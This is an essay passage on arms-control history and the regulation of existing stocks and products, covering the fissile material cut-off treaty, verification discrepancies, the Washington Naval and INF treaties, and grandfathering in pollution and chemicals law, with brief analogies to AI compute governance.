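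The UN General Assembly called for the treaty in December 1993. Diplomats call it the fissile material cut-off treaty, after the collective name for the two materials. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that acts only by consensus, was given the job and asked a Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, to find terms on which its members would negotiate. His March 1995 report proposed a verifiable treaty "banning the production of fissile material" for nuclear weapons (Conference on Disarmament, 1995).

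That wording does not mention stocks. Pakistan, Algeria, Iran and Egypt had insisted on a mandate that did, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995). India and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) wanted to cover only future production. Shannon won agreement on his mandate by recording that any delegation could raise past production once the talks began, which postponed the argument. The Conference agreed to set up a negotiating committee in August 1998, but the negotiations had still not begun according to NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, last updated in April 2026.

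Podvig (2024), in *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives estimates of what each country had available for weapons in 2023:

| Country | HEU (tonnes) | Plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 | 88 |
| United States | 361 | 38.4 |
| France | 25 | 6 |
| Britain | 22 | 3.2 |
| China | 14 | 2.9 |
| Pakistan | 5 | 0.5 |
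| India | none | 0.7 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| North Korea | 0.7 | 0.04 |

The five nuclear-weapon states all stopped producing fissile material for weapons between the late 1980s and the early 1990s, and all except China announced a formal moratorium. A ban on future production would therefore require very little change from most of them. *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons*, from Pakistan's UN mission in Geneva, dismisses such caps as "cost free" for states that refuse to discuss their own stocks. In October 2024 a Pakistani envoy told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that a cut-off alone was a "non-starter" because it would "perpetuate asymmetries", as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan rejects fissile material ban* (2024) reported.

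Pakistan has more material available for weapons than India does, but it worries most about an Indian stock that the table does not show. India holds about nine tonnes of plutonium from its power reactors, which it has neither put under international inspection nor promised to keep out of weapons. Podvig thinks India is unlikely to put this reactor-grade plutonium straight into bombs, though India could use it to fuel a breeder reactor that produces weapons-grade plutonium. He suggests a separate arrangement to show that this material stays out of weapons, which would answer Pakistan's complaint without requiring India to give anything up. Pakistan may also have a less principled reason to wait, since its four reactors at Khushab can produce up to 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for perhaps eight warheads.

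Some states without nuclear weapons share the objection for a different reason. They fear that once they sign a cut-off treaty, they will lose all leverage over the countries that keep their stocks.

None of this made progress in 2026. The American representative told the Conference that China was the only one of the five without a moratorium, according to *Strat View 2026* (2026), published by the Pakistani think tank CISS. In May, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars all but those five from having nuclear weapons, failed for the third time in a row to agree on a review document, according to Dawn's *Nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament talks fail* (2026). Pakistan took over the presidency of the Conference in August.

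### Checking a halt and checking a history

Inspectors would check a cut-off mostly by watching factories. They could confirm that closed enrichment and reprocessing plants stay closed, and measure what goes in and out of working civilian plants from the day the treaty starts. France has dismantled its military plants and invited observers to see the result. Inspectors would not need to open warheads or know how much plutonium a reactor made before the treaty.

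Inspectors would need to know both to account fully for the past. Podvig expects no state to allow the close access to weapons that this would require. One workaround is "deferred verification", in which a state declares its total now and inspectors check the secret part later, as it leaves the weapons programme. Until then, which could be years, the other side has to take much of the declaration on trust.

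A halt is still not easy to verify. The administration of George W. Bush decided that no realistic inspection system could verify the treaty "in any meaningful way", arguing that adequate inspections would be too intrusive and too expensive. The Acronym Institute considered this finding potentially fatal to the whole project. The treaty would also leave some HEU production legal, such as fuel for submarines, whose designs navies keep secret. A full inventory of everything a country has ever made is harder to verify, because inspectors must rule out hidden plants and diverted submarine fuel, as they would for a halt, and also reconstruct several decades of production.

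### South Africa's missing uranium

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, dismantled them and joined the NPT in July 1991. That October it submitted a declaration of all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects such material, but did not mention that it had ever had bombs. The IAEA's members asked the agency to check whether the declaration was complete.

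All the HEU had come from one pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the amount that enters a plant must equal the amount that leaves plus whatever is stuck inside. The inspectors took the uranium-235 in the natural uranium feed and subtracted what was in the low-enriched product and in the depleted leftovers (tails). The remainder was the amount of HEU the plant should have produced.

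The inspectors in South Africa had unusually good records. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of the South African logs went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors also got electricity data from 1980 onwards, which would help them detect any enrichment missing from the logs. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that the records agreed with one another, but that the amounts of uranium-235 did not balance.

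The most likely cause was the tails, which the plant's managers thought nearly worthless and had never measured carefully. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, reconstructed the size of the problem from figures that South Africa had released or that had leaked. There were 370,643 kilograms of tails in about 600 cylinders, with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456%, give or take 0.071 percentage points. Multiplied by the total mass of tails, that uncertainty comes to 263 kilograms of uranium-235, or 526 kilograms at the usual margin of two standard deviations.

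Cochran estimated that the plant's total HEU output would have been enough for 12 bombs of the Hiroshima type, at roughly 55 kilograms of uranium-235 each. The margin of error was therefore enough for nine bombs, more than South Africa had built. The actual discrepancy was at most about 105 kilograms, less than a fifth of the margin but still nearly enough for two bombs. American officials were suspicious. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium* quoted the director of the CIA as having "some concerns about the accuracy" of the declaration.

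In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament about the bombs, a day after officials finished destroying the programme's documents. Inspectors had visited an air force range in the Kalahari desert in 1992, where their hosts showed them a metal building used for storage, and had reported no evidence of nuclear tests. South Africa never tested there, but the inspectors later learned that they had missed two shafts ready for underground tests.

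By September 1993 the agency had carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections, and had reviewed many thousands of records, including technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to this plant. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes a "substantial reduction" in the discrepancy and calls it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have made no more than South Africa had declared. The inspectors had not eliminated the discrepancy, and had yet to resolve a similar one at a second plant that made only low-enriched uranium. They accepted the remaining doubt, which was easier to do because South Africa had given up its weapons and opened every site they asked to see.

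### North Korea's extra plutonium

The agency was meanwhile checking North Korea's first declaration, with a very different result. In 1992 North Korea declared about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for even a crude bomb. It said the plutonium came from damaged fuel rods that it had reprocessed in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste. If both had come from the same batch of fuel, their isotopes should have matched, but they did not. The plutonium also did not fit the history North Korea had given for the fuel. According to an IAEA account on a United Nations website, North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times and so had more plutonium than it had declared.

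The inspectors could not tell how much more plutonium there was. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives the range as "grams or kilograms". *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) puts the possible total at 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for about one or two bombs. Samples of the waste would probably have settled the question, and the agency asked to take them at two sites where it suspected North Korea had put some. Inspectors had briefly visited the first site once, in September 1992, and had seen what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building had a lower level they had not been shown. North Korea refused further access, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT,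 and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement.

The size of a discrepancy is much weaker evidence of cheating than what happens when inspectors ask about it. The gaps in South Africa and North Korea each represented enough material for about the same number of bombs. South Africa's had an innocent explanation that inspectors could test against records and cylinders. In North Korea, the samples contradicted a specific claim, and the government blocked the obvious way to find out why.

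### How 2.4 tonnes of American plutonium went missing on paper

Even a government auditing itself, with full access to its own sites, can fail to make the figures add up. The United States published a history of its plutonium in 1996 and updated it in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012). The sum runs like this:

| | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Produced or acquired, 1944–2009 | 111.7 |
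| Used in tests, discarded, decayed or otherwise removed | −14.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Should remain | 97.8 |
| Actual inventory, September 2009 | 95.4 |
| Unexplained | 2.4 |

Accountants call the last line, 2.4 tonnes, the inventory difference. It is only about 2% of everything the country made or acquired, but a weapon needs very little plutonium. The Nautilus Institute's *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle* assumes 5 kilograms per warhead, so 2.4 tonnes would make 480. The institute's *Setting the Record Straight about Plutonium Production in North Korea* gives 8 kilograms for a crude device, so the same amount would make 300.

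The difference could have arisen without anyone stealing or hiding plutonium, because plutonium sticks to pipes and early instruments measured it badly in scrap and waste. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the 1996 history, attributes 68% of the difference at that time to the years before the late 1960s, when instruments and calculations of reactor output were less accurate. The plants that handled the most plutonium also had the largest differences, as one would expect from measurement error. The department did not rule out theft on principle, and says it investigated every difference for that reason.

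Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for warheads, shows how such a gap arises. Between 1954 and 1970 its staff recorded 332.5 kilograms of plutonium in waste sent to Idaho for burial. Researchers who rechecked the figures in 1995 got 1,101.2 kilograms. The extra 769 kilograms, about 150 warheads' worth, had been buried in Idaho while the records still listed it as part of the stock. Workers clearing out Rocky Flats and the Hanford site in Washington State found another 0.4 tonnes, which is why the gap had fallen from the 2.8 tonnes given in the 1996 history.

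Further research may not fully resolve the discrepancy. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* gives a preliminary estimate of 12.7 tonnes of plutonium discarded by 2009, compared with 7.8 tonnes in the official balance. If that estimate were right, the United States would have about 2.5 tonnes more plutonium than its records could explain, instead of a shortfall.

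A Russian or Chinese analyst cannot independently tell from these figures whether the material is buried waste or a hidden reserve. US officials could show where they think the material went, but much of their evidence is their own estimate of what old waste contains.

### What states can limit without a full inventory

Inspectors looking for new production can verify a cut-off without resolving errors like these. If the American records are wrong by 2.4 tonnes when a treaty starts, they will be wrong by the same amount ten years later. Existing stocks therefore do not strictly rule out a cut-off, but they make one harder to negotiate, because a treaty that ignores stocks would leave Russia with more than a hundred times as much weapons-usable HEU as Pakistan and would forbid Pakistan to catch up.

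States can also shrink their stocks without agreeing on the totals. After the Cold War, Russia turned about 500 tonnes of HEU from its weapons programme into reactor fuel under an agreement with the United States, and never had to declare how much it had left. This method's weakness is that the owner decides what counts as surplus. A parallel agreement for each country to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium effectively ended when Russia suspended it in 2016, though both governments said they would still keep that plutonium out of weapons.

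The uncertainty becomes more serious as arsenals get smaller. Enough hidden metal for 480 warheads could have added 31% to the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed. If two countries had agreed to keep 200 warheads each, the same reserve could more than triple one side's arsenal. A state would still have to turn the metal into warheads and find missiles for them, which takes time and might be noticed, but its rival would have to plan for the possibility. An AI agreement that capped total computing power would have a similar problem with chips sold before anyone kept a register.

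That problem will not arise soon for nuclear weapons, because nobody is negotiating cuts that deep. Mukhatzhanova (2026) notes in *Nuclear Disarmament and Arms Control* that the long decline in warhead numbers has stopped and is about to reverse. If governments return to the subject of deep cuts, better surveys of old waste could narrow the American gap. An exact figure will probably never be available, because the people who buried the waste did not measure it properly.

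## Battleships and missiles scrapped after deployment

Twice in the twentieth century, governments agreed to destroy large numbers of major weapons that they had already built or partly built, and then did so. They scrapped battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and nuclear missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. These treaties are the strongest historical evidence that deployment does not have to prevent a later agreement, although battleships are much easier to keep track of than a few kilograms of plutonium.

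### Hughes's offer

Governments had tried to limit armaments earlier, when there was less to scrap. Their attempt at The Hague in 1899 produced only a resolution calling limits on military spending "extremely desirable", and before the second Hague conference, in 1907, Germany refused to discuss disarmament. The First World War removed Germany from the naval competition, and by 1921 the main rivals were the United States, Britain and Japan, which had fought on the same side.

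US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 with an unexpected offer to scrap thirty American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships of the time). In return, Britain and Japan would make comparable cuts, and nobody would start another capital ship for ten years (Harding and Hughes 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). Fifteen of the American ships were still under construction. The United States had spent more than $330 million on those fifteen, and some were over 80% complete. The other fifteen were older ships. Under the proposal, the three navies would scrap 66 ships totalling 1,878,043 tons, according to an Associated Press count printed in the Tampa Times that day.

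Hughes argued that each navy was building because the others were, so rules for continuing the race would only prolong it. He based his proposed ratio on the fleets as they stood, with credit for work already done on unfinished ships, which gave ten for the United States, ten for Britain and six for Japan. A ratio based on national needs would have been hard to settle, because every government could claim to need more. Japan wanted slightly more than six. In the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes replied that existing strength would give Japan something nearer five, and that the alternatives were "competition in production or stopping where we are". The existing fleets made this negotiation easier because they gave the three governments a ratio that none of them had invented.

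Japan accepted the ratio. The head of its delegation, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, saw that mutual cuts would also shrink the American fleet and the threat it posed, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The three powers also agreed not to build new bases or fortifications in large areas of the Pacific. An American envoy wrote in a 1930 telegram, published by the U.S. State Department, that Japan had consented in return for that promise.

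The official report of New Zealand's delegate, John Salmond, held by the National Library of New Zealand, lists the results:

| Power | Capital ships given up | Tons given up | Capital ships kept | Tons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 845,740 | 18 | 500,650 |
| British Empire | 20 | over 400,000 | 22 | 580,450 |
| Japan | 18 | over 400,000 | 10 | 301,320 |
| France | none | none | 10 | 221,170 |
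| Italy | none | none | 10 | 182,800 |

If unfinished ships count at their planned size, the three largest navies gave up more capital-ship tonnage than they kept. The American tonnage in the table is what Hughes offered to give up in November. The United States actually gave up slightly less, because it finished two of its fifteen new ships.

### The price of one finished ship

It finished them because of a quarrel over a Japanese battleship, the *Mutsu*. Hughes's plan let each navy keep one very recent ship, but listed the *Mutsu* for scrapping as launched but incomplete. A dispatch in *The Naval Ratio* (Papers Past) reported that month that Japanese newspapers objected that the navy had already commissioned it. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, adds that donations from schoolchildren had paid for much of the ship. Kato pleaded to keep it because feeling in Japan was so strong.

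The talks deadlocked on 30 November. Two weeks later Hughes, Kato and the British delegate Arthur Balfour settled the matter in meetings at Hughes's home. The naval history site Navy General Board reconstructs these meetings from the minutes. Hughes said that if Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the other two countries would "have to build". He asked to keep two nearly finished American battleships, the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia*. Balfour asked for two ships of a very large new British design but accepted two of 35,000 tons. In exchange, all three navies agreed to scrap more of their older ships.

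So the treaty left the world with five modern battleships that Hughes had meant to prevent, including two that Britain had not started building. The two British ships would be more powerful than the American ones. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* calculated that each British ship could fire a 20,000-pound broadside, against 16,800 pounds for each American ship.

Japan gave up the *Tosa*, which was still in the shipyard, but would not give up the *Mutsu*, which had a crew and public support. This is a very clear example of weak foreclosure, because finishing one ship a few weeks before the conference made the agreement considerably worse, but the negotiators still kept the ratio.

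### Why the money already spent did not stop them

By the time of the treaty, the United States had spent $332 million on its unfinished ships, most of which it could not recover whether or not it finished them. It still had to decide whether to spend more on completing and crewing them, and then on building successors to match whatever Britain and Japan built in reply. A battleship earns no income, so its owner saves money by scrapping it, provided its rivals do the same.

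All three governments badly wanted to save money. The American public was in a deep recession and had just voted against the party of naval expansion, according to Somogyi and Blanton's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2022). Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy* reports that the British Foreign Secretary, Lord Curzon, feared a failed conference would force Britain into an arms race it could not afford. The four giant ships Britain was planning would have cost about £10 million each.

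Kato was less sure about the savings. On the voyage home in March 1922, he told a Japanese newspaper that the world was wrong to expect a great financial gain, according to Papers Past's *The Naval Holiday*. He had some reason for doubt, since the treaty let each navy spend the money on other kinds of ship.

The signatories did scrap the ships. The treaty named every capital ship that each power could keep, so anyone who saw another one in service would know it was illegal. Governments could follow most of the work without formal inspectors. In December 1922 the American ambassador in Tokyo reported that Japan had stopped work on four unfinished ships and partly dismantled eleven others. Time reported that the US Navy finished its scrapping within the eighteen months allowed.

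### Where the rivalry went

Hughes had also proposed limiting cruisers and destroyers to 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, and 270,000 for Japan. The conference rejected these limits, largely because Britain wanted to abolish submarines and, when the others refused, would not limit the ships that hunted them. According to Salmond, Britain argued that its navy had needed at least 3,000 vessels during the war to deal with German submarines, though usually only nine or ten had operated near Britain at any one time. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have. Within a year, US Navy Secretary Edwin Denby drew attention to cruisers, aircraft carriers, submarines and aircraft in his annual report.

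The treaty limited aircraft carrier tonnage, but the limit was far above what any navy had built. Somogyi and Blanton point out that the navies had nearly filled their battleship allowances but used little of their carrier allowances. The treaty also let each power convert two condemned hulls into carriers. The Americans converted the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and the Japanese converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, both of which Hughes had listed for scrapping. The two Japanese ships took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

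The treaty set no limit on aircraft themselves. Hughes's proposal stated in a note that a limit was not practicable because builders could easily adapt some types of commercial aircraft for naval use. This is the *dual-use* problem, in which the same object serves both permitted and restricted purposes. Salmond regretted the omission. He correctly predicted that aircraft would become the most formidable threat to battleships, and warned that the treaty held back battleships while leaving aircraft free to develop.

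A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to close these gaps but failed. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* records a 1929 conversation in which Japan insisted that it had never committed itself to a ratio for smaller ships. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, over the objections of Japanese admirals who thought 60% of the American heavy-cruiser force too little. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would not renew, and by 1938 the main naval powers were building without effective limits.

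The battleship limits therefore lasted about fifteen years. Japan had invaded Manchuria and its government no longer wanted to accept a smaller navy than Britain and the United States, so it would be unfair to blame the limits' collapse on the move into carriers and cruisers. But capping one class of weapon did shift much effort into the classes that negotiators had found too hard to limit.

### Missiles in Europe

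The INF Treaty went further and abolished a whole class of weapon. Its origins go back to the 1970s, when the Soviet Union started replacing its older medium-range missiles with the SS-20, which carried three warheads up to 5,000 kilometres. The SS-20 was also mobile, so its crews could hide it and move it quickly.

In December 1979 the NATO governments adopted a "dual-track" strategy. The United States would negotiate with Moscow while preparing to deploy 572 missiles in Western Europe from December 1983 (464 ground-launched cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles). According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), the Soviets at first refused to talk unless NATO withdrew its decision, then dropped that condition in July 1980.

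In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and their predecessors. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap missiles already in service, while the United States would have given up missiles it had not yet deployed. Moscow instead proposed a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft on each side, which would have counted British and French forces towards the Western total and allowed no new American missiles in Europe. Neither side conceded enough for an agreement. The Soviets walked out of the talks on 23 November 1983, and the American deployments went ahead in West Germany, Italy and Britain.

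The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. At Reykjavik in October 1986 he and Reagan agreed on a limit of 100 warheads each, none of them in Europe. In July 1987 Gorbachev accepted the complete elimination of both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban was simpler to verify, because any SS-20 found after the deadline was a breach. If each side had kept 100 warheads, inspectors would have had to distinguish permitted SS-20s from forbidden ones.

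By May 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors checked each side's baseline declaration, watched the destruction and made short-notice visits to former missile sites.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

One remaining complication was that the Soviet Union still made a legal missile, the SS-25, that looked like the banned SS-20. The INF Treaty did not cover the SS-25 because it was an intercontinental missile, and its range was too long. Its first stage resembled that of the SS-20, and it left the factory in a similar canister on a similar railcar. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the main difference was in the upper part. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage of the SS-25 was 20 centimetres longer.

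Workers assembled the SS-25 at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, in a plant that had also made the SS-20. The negotiators' solution was to station up to 30 American inspectors permanently outside the plant, for as long as thirteen years:

1. The inspectors watched the gates day and night and patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter, but could not go inside.
2. They weighed and measured any railcar large enough and heavy enough to hold a banned missile.
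3. They could use an imaging machine to find the length and diameter of the missile in its canister.
4. Eight times a year they could choose a canister and have it opened, in case someone had put an SS-20 inside.

The United States made no permitted missile that looked like a banned one, but for reciprocity it allowed Soviet inspectors at the gates of a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made Pershing II rocket motors.

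The two sides kept the monitoring going even after a missile left Votkinsk during a dispute in March 1990, an episode that The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) calls a rare low point. By watching a few gates, the inspectors could check a ban on one product without learning everything about the factory or stopping its legal work. This was possible because a missile is too big to carry out unnoticed. Guards at the gate of an AI laboratory could similarly count racks of chips entering and leaving, but could not stop someone from sending a model out over a network.

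### The end of the INF Treaty

The gate inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled. The treaty later collapsed in a dispute over a new weapon. The United States accused Russia of developing and deploying a cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range above 500 kilometres. Russia denied it, and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could hold banned cruise missiles because they resembled launchers on US warships. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested that Russia could exhibit its missile to make its case and the Americans could do something similar with their launchers.

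The two governments never resolved either complaint. Congress had already authorised $58 million to develop a new American missile with a range the treaty banned, according to Russia Matters. President Trump also objected that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build such missiles without limit. The United States formally withdrew on 2 August 2019 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile later that month.

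The treaty had lasted 31 years when it failed. The original scrapping still had a lasting effect, because neither country brought back the SS-20s or Pershing IIs. But the treaty's failure shows that countries still know how to build weapons after destroying them, so a limit lasts only if the parties continue to want it.

### Does deployment create the incentive to limit?

Supporters of a new weapon sometimes defend it as a *bargaining chip*, a weapon built so that its removal can be traded for a concession from a rival. A government with nothing comparable to offer is asking its rival to disarm without getting anything in return. Once that government deploys its own weapon, the rival has a reason to negotiate. If this is right, deploying more systems may sometimes make an agreement more likely.

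The INF Treaty is the usual example of deployment helping to produce an agreement, and the timing is consistent with that. In 1981 Moscow rejected almost the same bargain that it accepted in 1987, after several hundred American missiles had arrived in Europe. But the Soviet leadership had also changed, and Gorbachev wanted to reduce both tension and military spending. The immediate result of the deployment was that the Soviets walked out, and there were no talks for a year. One case is not enough to separate the effect of the missiles from that of the change in leadership. Most plausibly, the missiles made it easier for Gorbachev to give up the SS-20s because he could get something in return, but his predecessors would probably not have taken the same deal.

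The Washington conference also gives some support to the case for deploying a weapon to gain leverage. Hughes could make a serious demand because the United States had ships on the slipways and could afford to finish them. But Britain gained some of the same leverage for much less money. Navy General Board reports a consensus among historians that the British government formally ordered its four giant battleships a few weeks before the conference purely as bargaining chips, and that the Treasury never meant to pay for them. Hughes's proposal still credited Britain with giving up about 172,000 tons for ships that barely existed. This weakens the case for deployment, since a believable plan may be enough.

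Governments have also kept many of their supposed bargaining chips. American MIRVs did not lead the Soviet Union to accept a ban on MIRVs, and it had its own a few years later. In 1973 Kissinger urged the Pentagon to keep developing long-range cruise missiles, partly as something to trade in the SALT talks. The armed services came to value them, and the Navy later put them on its ships. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in long-range missiles if Reagan would confine the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned space-based missile defence, to the laboratory. Reagan refused. Gorbachev later dropped that condition for a deal on medium-range missiles and signed the INF Treaty.

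The difference seems to be how much the owner wanted to keep the weapon. American battleships were expensive and unpopular with voters, and the Pershing IIs had drawn large protests in West Germany, the only country that hosted them. MIRVs and cruise missiles added striking power cheaply, and the people running those programmes had strong reasons to defend them. A government that builds something for leverage therefore has to be confident that it will still be willing to give it up several years later, when more people have a stake in it. That would be a risky assumption about an AI system that was already making money or doing useful military work.

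### What made the scrapping possible

Both treaties depended on only a few parties. Three navies did all the scrapping under the 1922 treaty, and two governments owned all the missiles that the INF Treaty covered. West Germany complicated the INF talks because Moscow wanted to include its 72 older Pershing missiles, which carried American warheads. The dispute eased only when Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to dismantle them separately. By 2019, China's absence from the INF Treaty had become a problem.

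The weapons were also large and countable. A capital ship took years to build and could not be mistaken for anything else. The SS-20 was easier to hide, which is why the INF Treaty needed inspectors and the naval treaty did not. But the missile still required a launcher, a base and a factory with a railway line.

The parties were only roughly equal. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and Japan accepted a smaller fleet than its rivals. But each side saw the other give up weapons, and each kept others that could serve much the same purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union still had thousands of long-range warheads that could reach the targets of the missiles they destroyed. Most governments would find it harder to scrap something they could not replace.

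Finally, governments owned the weapons, and civilians did not depend on them. Shipyard workers lost jobs when the navies broke up the ships, but banks and hospitals kept working. Hughes could offer in a speech to scrap fifteen of the ships because his government owned them. A half-built AI data centre usually belongs to a company that expects to earn money from it, and it may cost far more than a half-built battleship. A government that wanted to scrap one would probably have to buy out the owner or fight the owner in court.

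## Chemicals, e-cigarettes and AI systems sold before the rules

When governments restrict a product that is already on sale, they usually write rules for future products and let existing ones stay on sale or in use, at least for a while. This is called *grandfathering*. The word comes from voting laws in the American South that excused men from literacy tests if their grandfathers had been able to vote, which in practice meant white men. Treaty drafters can get a similar result by defining a forbidden weapon so that existing ones fall outside the definition.

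### Why existing products get easier terms

Economists use the term *vintage-differentiated regulation* for rules whose strictness depends on when something was built. There are decent arguments for such rules. Fitting a pollution filter to a power station during construction is usually much cheaper than adding one twenty years later. An owner who invested under the old rules could not have planned for the new ones, so changing the terms afterwards seems unfair. People may also already rely on the product. Finally, existing owners are organised and will fight a rule that threatens them, while future owners are not yet there to object, so exempting existing plants may be the only way to get the rule passed.

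The main drawback is that strict rules for new products make old ones worth keeping. Suppose an old power station costs $40 to run and emits 10 kilograms of sulphur dioxide per unit of electricity. A new one would cost $38, including construction, and emit 4 kilograms, so the owner replaces the old station. Now suppose a new rule requires filters on new stations only, which cuts their emissions to 1 kilogram but raises their cost to $43. The owner keeps the old station, and until it closes, emissions stay at 10 kilograms instead of falling to 4 as they would have without the rule.

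American air-pollution law is the standard example of exempting existing equipment from new rules. In the 1970s Congress set strict standards for new coal-fired power stations but exempted most existing ones. Decades later, many of these were still running without modern sulphur controls. Owners could lose the exemption by substantially modifying a station, so they also had a reason to put off improvements. Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation* argues that rules of this kind discourage investment and raise costs in the long run.

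The usual alternative is to cap total emissions and let owners trade permits. A government can still compensate the owners of old plants by giving them free permits. But an owner who closes a dirty plant can sell its permits, so the compensation no longer depends on keeping the plant open. A cap on AI computing power could work the same way, with free permits for existing data centres, although someone would have to measure how much computing each of them did.

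### The 62,000 chemicals

The US Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control dangerous industrial chemicals. When the agency began reviewing chemicals in 1979, about 62,000 were already on the market, and companies could keep selling each one unless the agency showed that it posed an unreasonable risk.

That was hard to do, as Stephenson (2009) explained in *Chemical Regulation*, testimony to Congress from its audit office. Before the EPA could make a company test an existing chemical, it had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a great deal of it and people or the environment might be heavily exposed. It also had to show that existing data were inadequate. The agency therefore often needed evidence of danger before it could require the tests that would provide such evidence.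 A testing rule could take two to ten years. In three decades the EPA required tests on about 200 chemicals, 0.3% of the original 62,000, and restricted only five existing chemicals or chemical groups.

New chemicals got somewhat closer attention. A manufacturer had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before production, and the agency could restrict a new chemical simply because it knew too little about it. But 85% of these notices contained no health or safety data, and the EPA did not often use its power to demand more. Congress had not required companies to test new chemicals either, so the exemption for old ones explains only part of the law's weakness.

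The United States chose to make its own regulator prove the danger of each chemical. The European Union also had many chemicals on the market, but in 2007 it began to shift the burden of proof to companies. Its REACH regulation required them to supply safety data on the chemicals they made or imported above certain volumes, including those already on sale, and gave them 11 years to comply in stages. This is good evidence that a large number of existing products does not by itself prevent a government from regulating them.

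The American inventory has kept growing. EPA figures now put it at 86,862 chemicals, of which 42,578 are known to be in use.

### The asbestos ban that failed in 1991

Asbestos was the main test of the 1976 law. Its fibres resist heat and friction, so manufacturers put it in insulation, pipes and car brakes. Inhaling them can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, often decades later. The EPA spent ten years on the problem and reviewed more than 100 studies. In 1989 it banned the manufacture, import and sale of almost all asbestos products, in stages that would have ended by 1997. It did not order anyone to remove asbestos already in place.

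Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The statute told the agency to use the "least burdensome" adequate measure. The judges held that the EPA should therefore have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and worked upwards, calculating costs and benefits at each step. The agency had compared a total ban only with no further regulation. The judges also objected to the cost. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would cost $128 million to $227 million and save about three lives over 13 years.

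Car brakes were a better case for the EPA. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths it expected to prevent, at a comparatively low cost. Nearly all new cars already had asbestos-free disc brakes, and the judges said they might have upheld a ban for new vehicles if the agency had properly considered milder measures. But the installed base mattered directly here, because millions of older cars had brakes designed around asbestos. A study for the EPA had warned that substitute linings might not be as safe in those cars. The agency had not estimated how many people might die in crashes as a result, or assessed whether the substitute fibres caused cancer.

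The judges had a point about the old cars, but their objection applied only to replacement parts. The EPA could have met it by banning asbestos in new vehicles first and giving the old ones time to wear out. According to Stephenson, the judges left one part of the ban in place, which covered asbestos products that were no longer on the market.

The ruling sent the rule back to the EPA for more work, and the agency could have tried again but gave up. Rothschild (2024) writes that lawyers long considered the act a dead letter after the asbestos case. If a rule on the country's best-known industrial carcinogen could not meet the test after ten years of work, officials had little reason to try with other substances.

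### A second ban, 35 years later

Congress rewrote the law in 2016, removing the "least burdensome" requirement and ordering the EPA to review existing chemicals on a schedule. In March 2024 the agency issued a ban on chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, noted that this was the first rule to come out of the new process.

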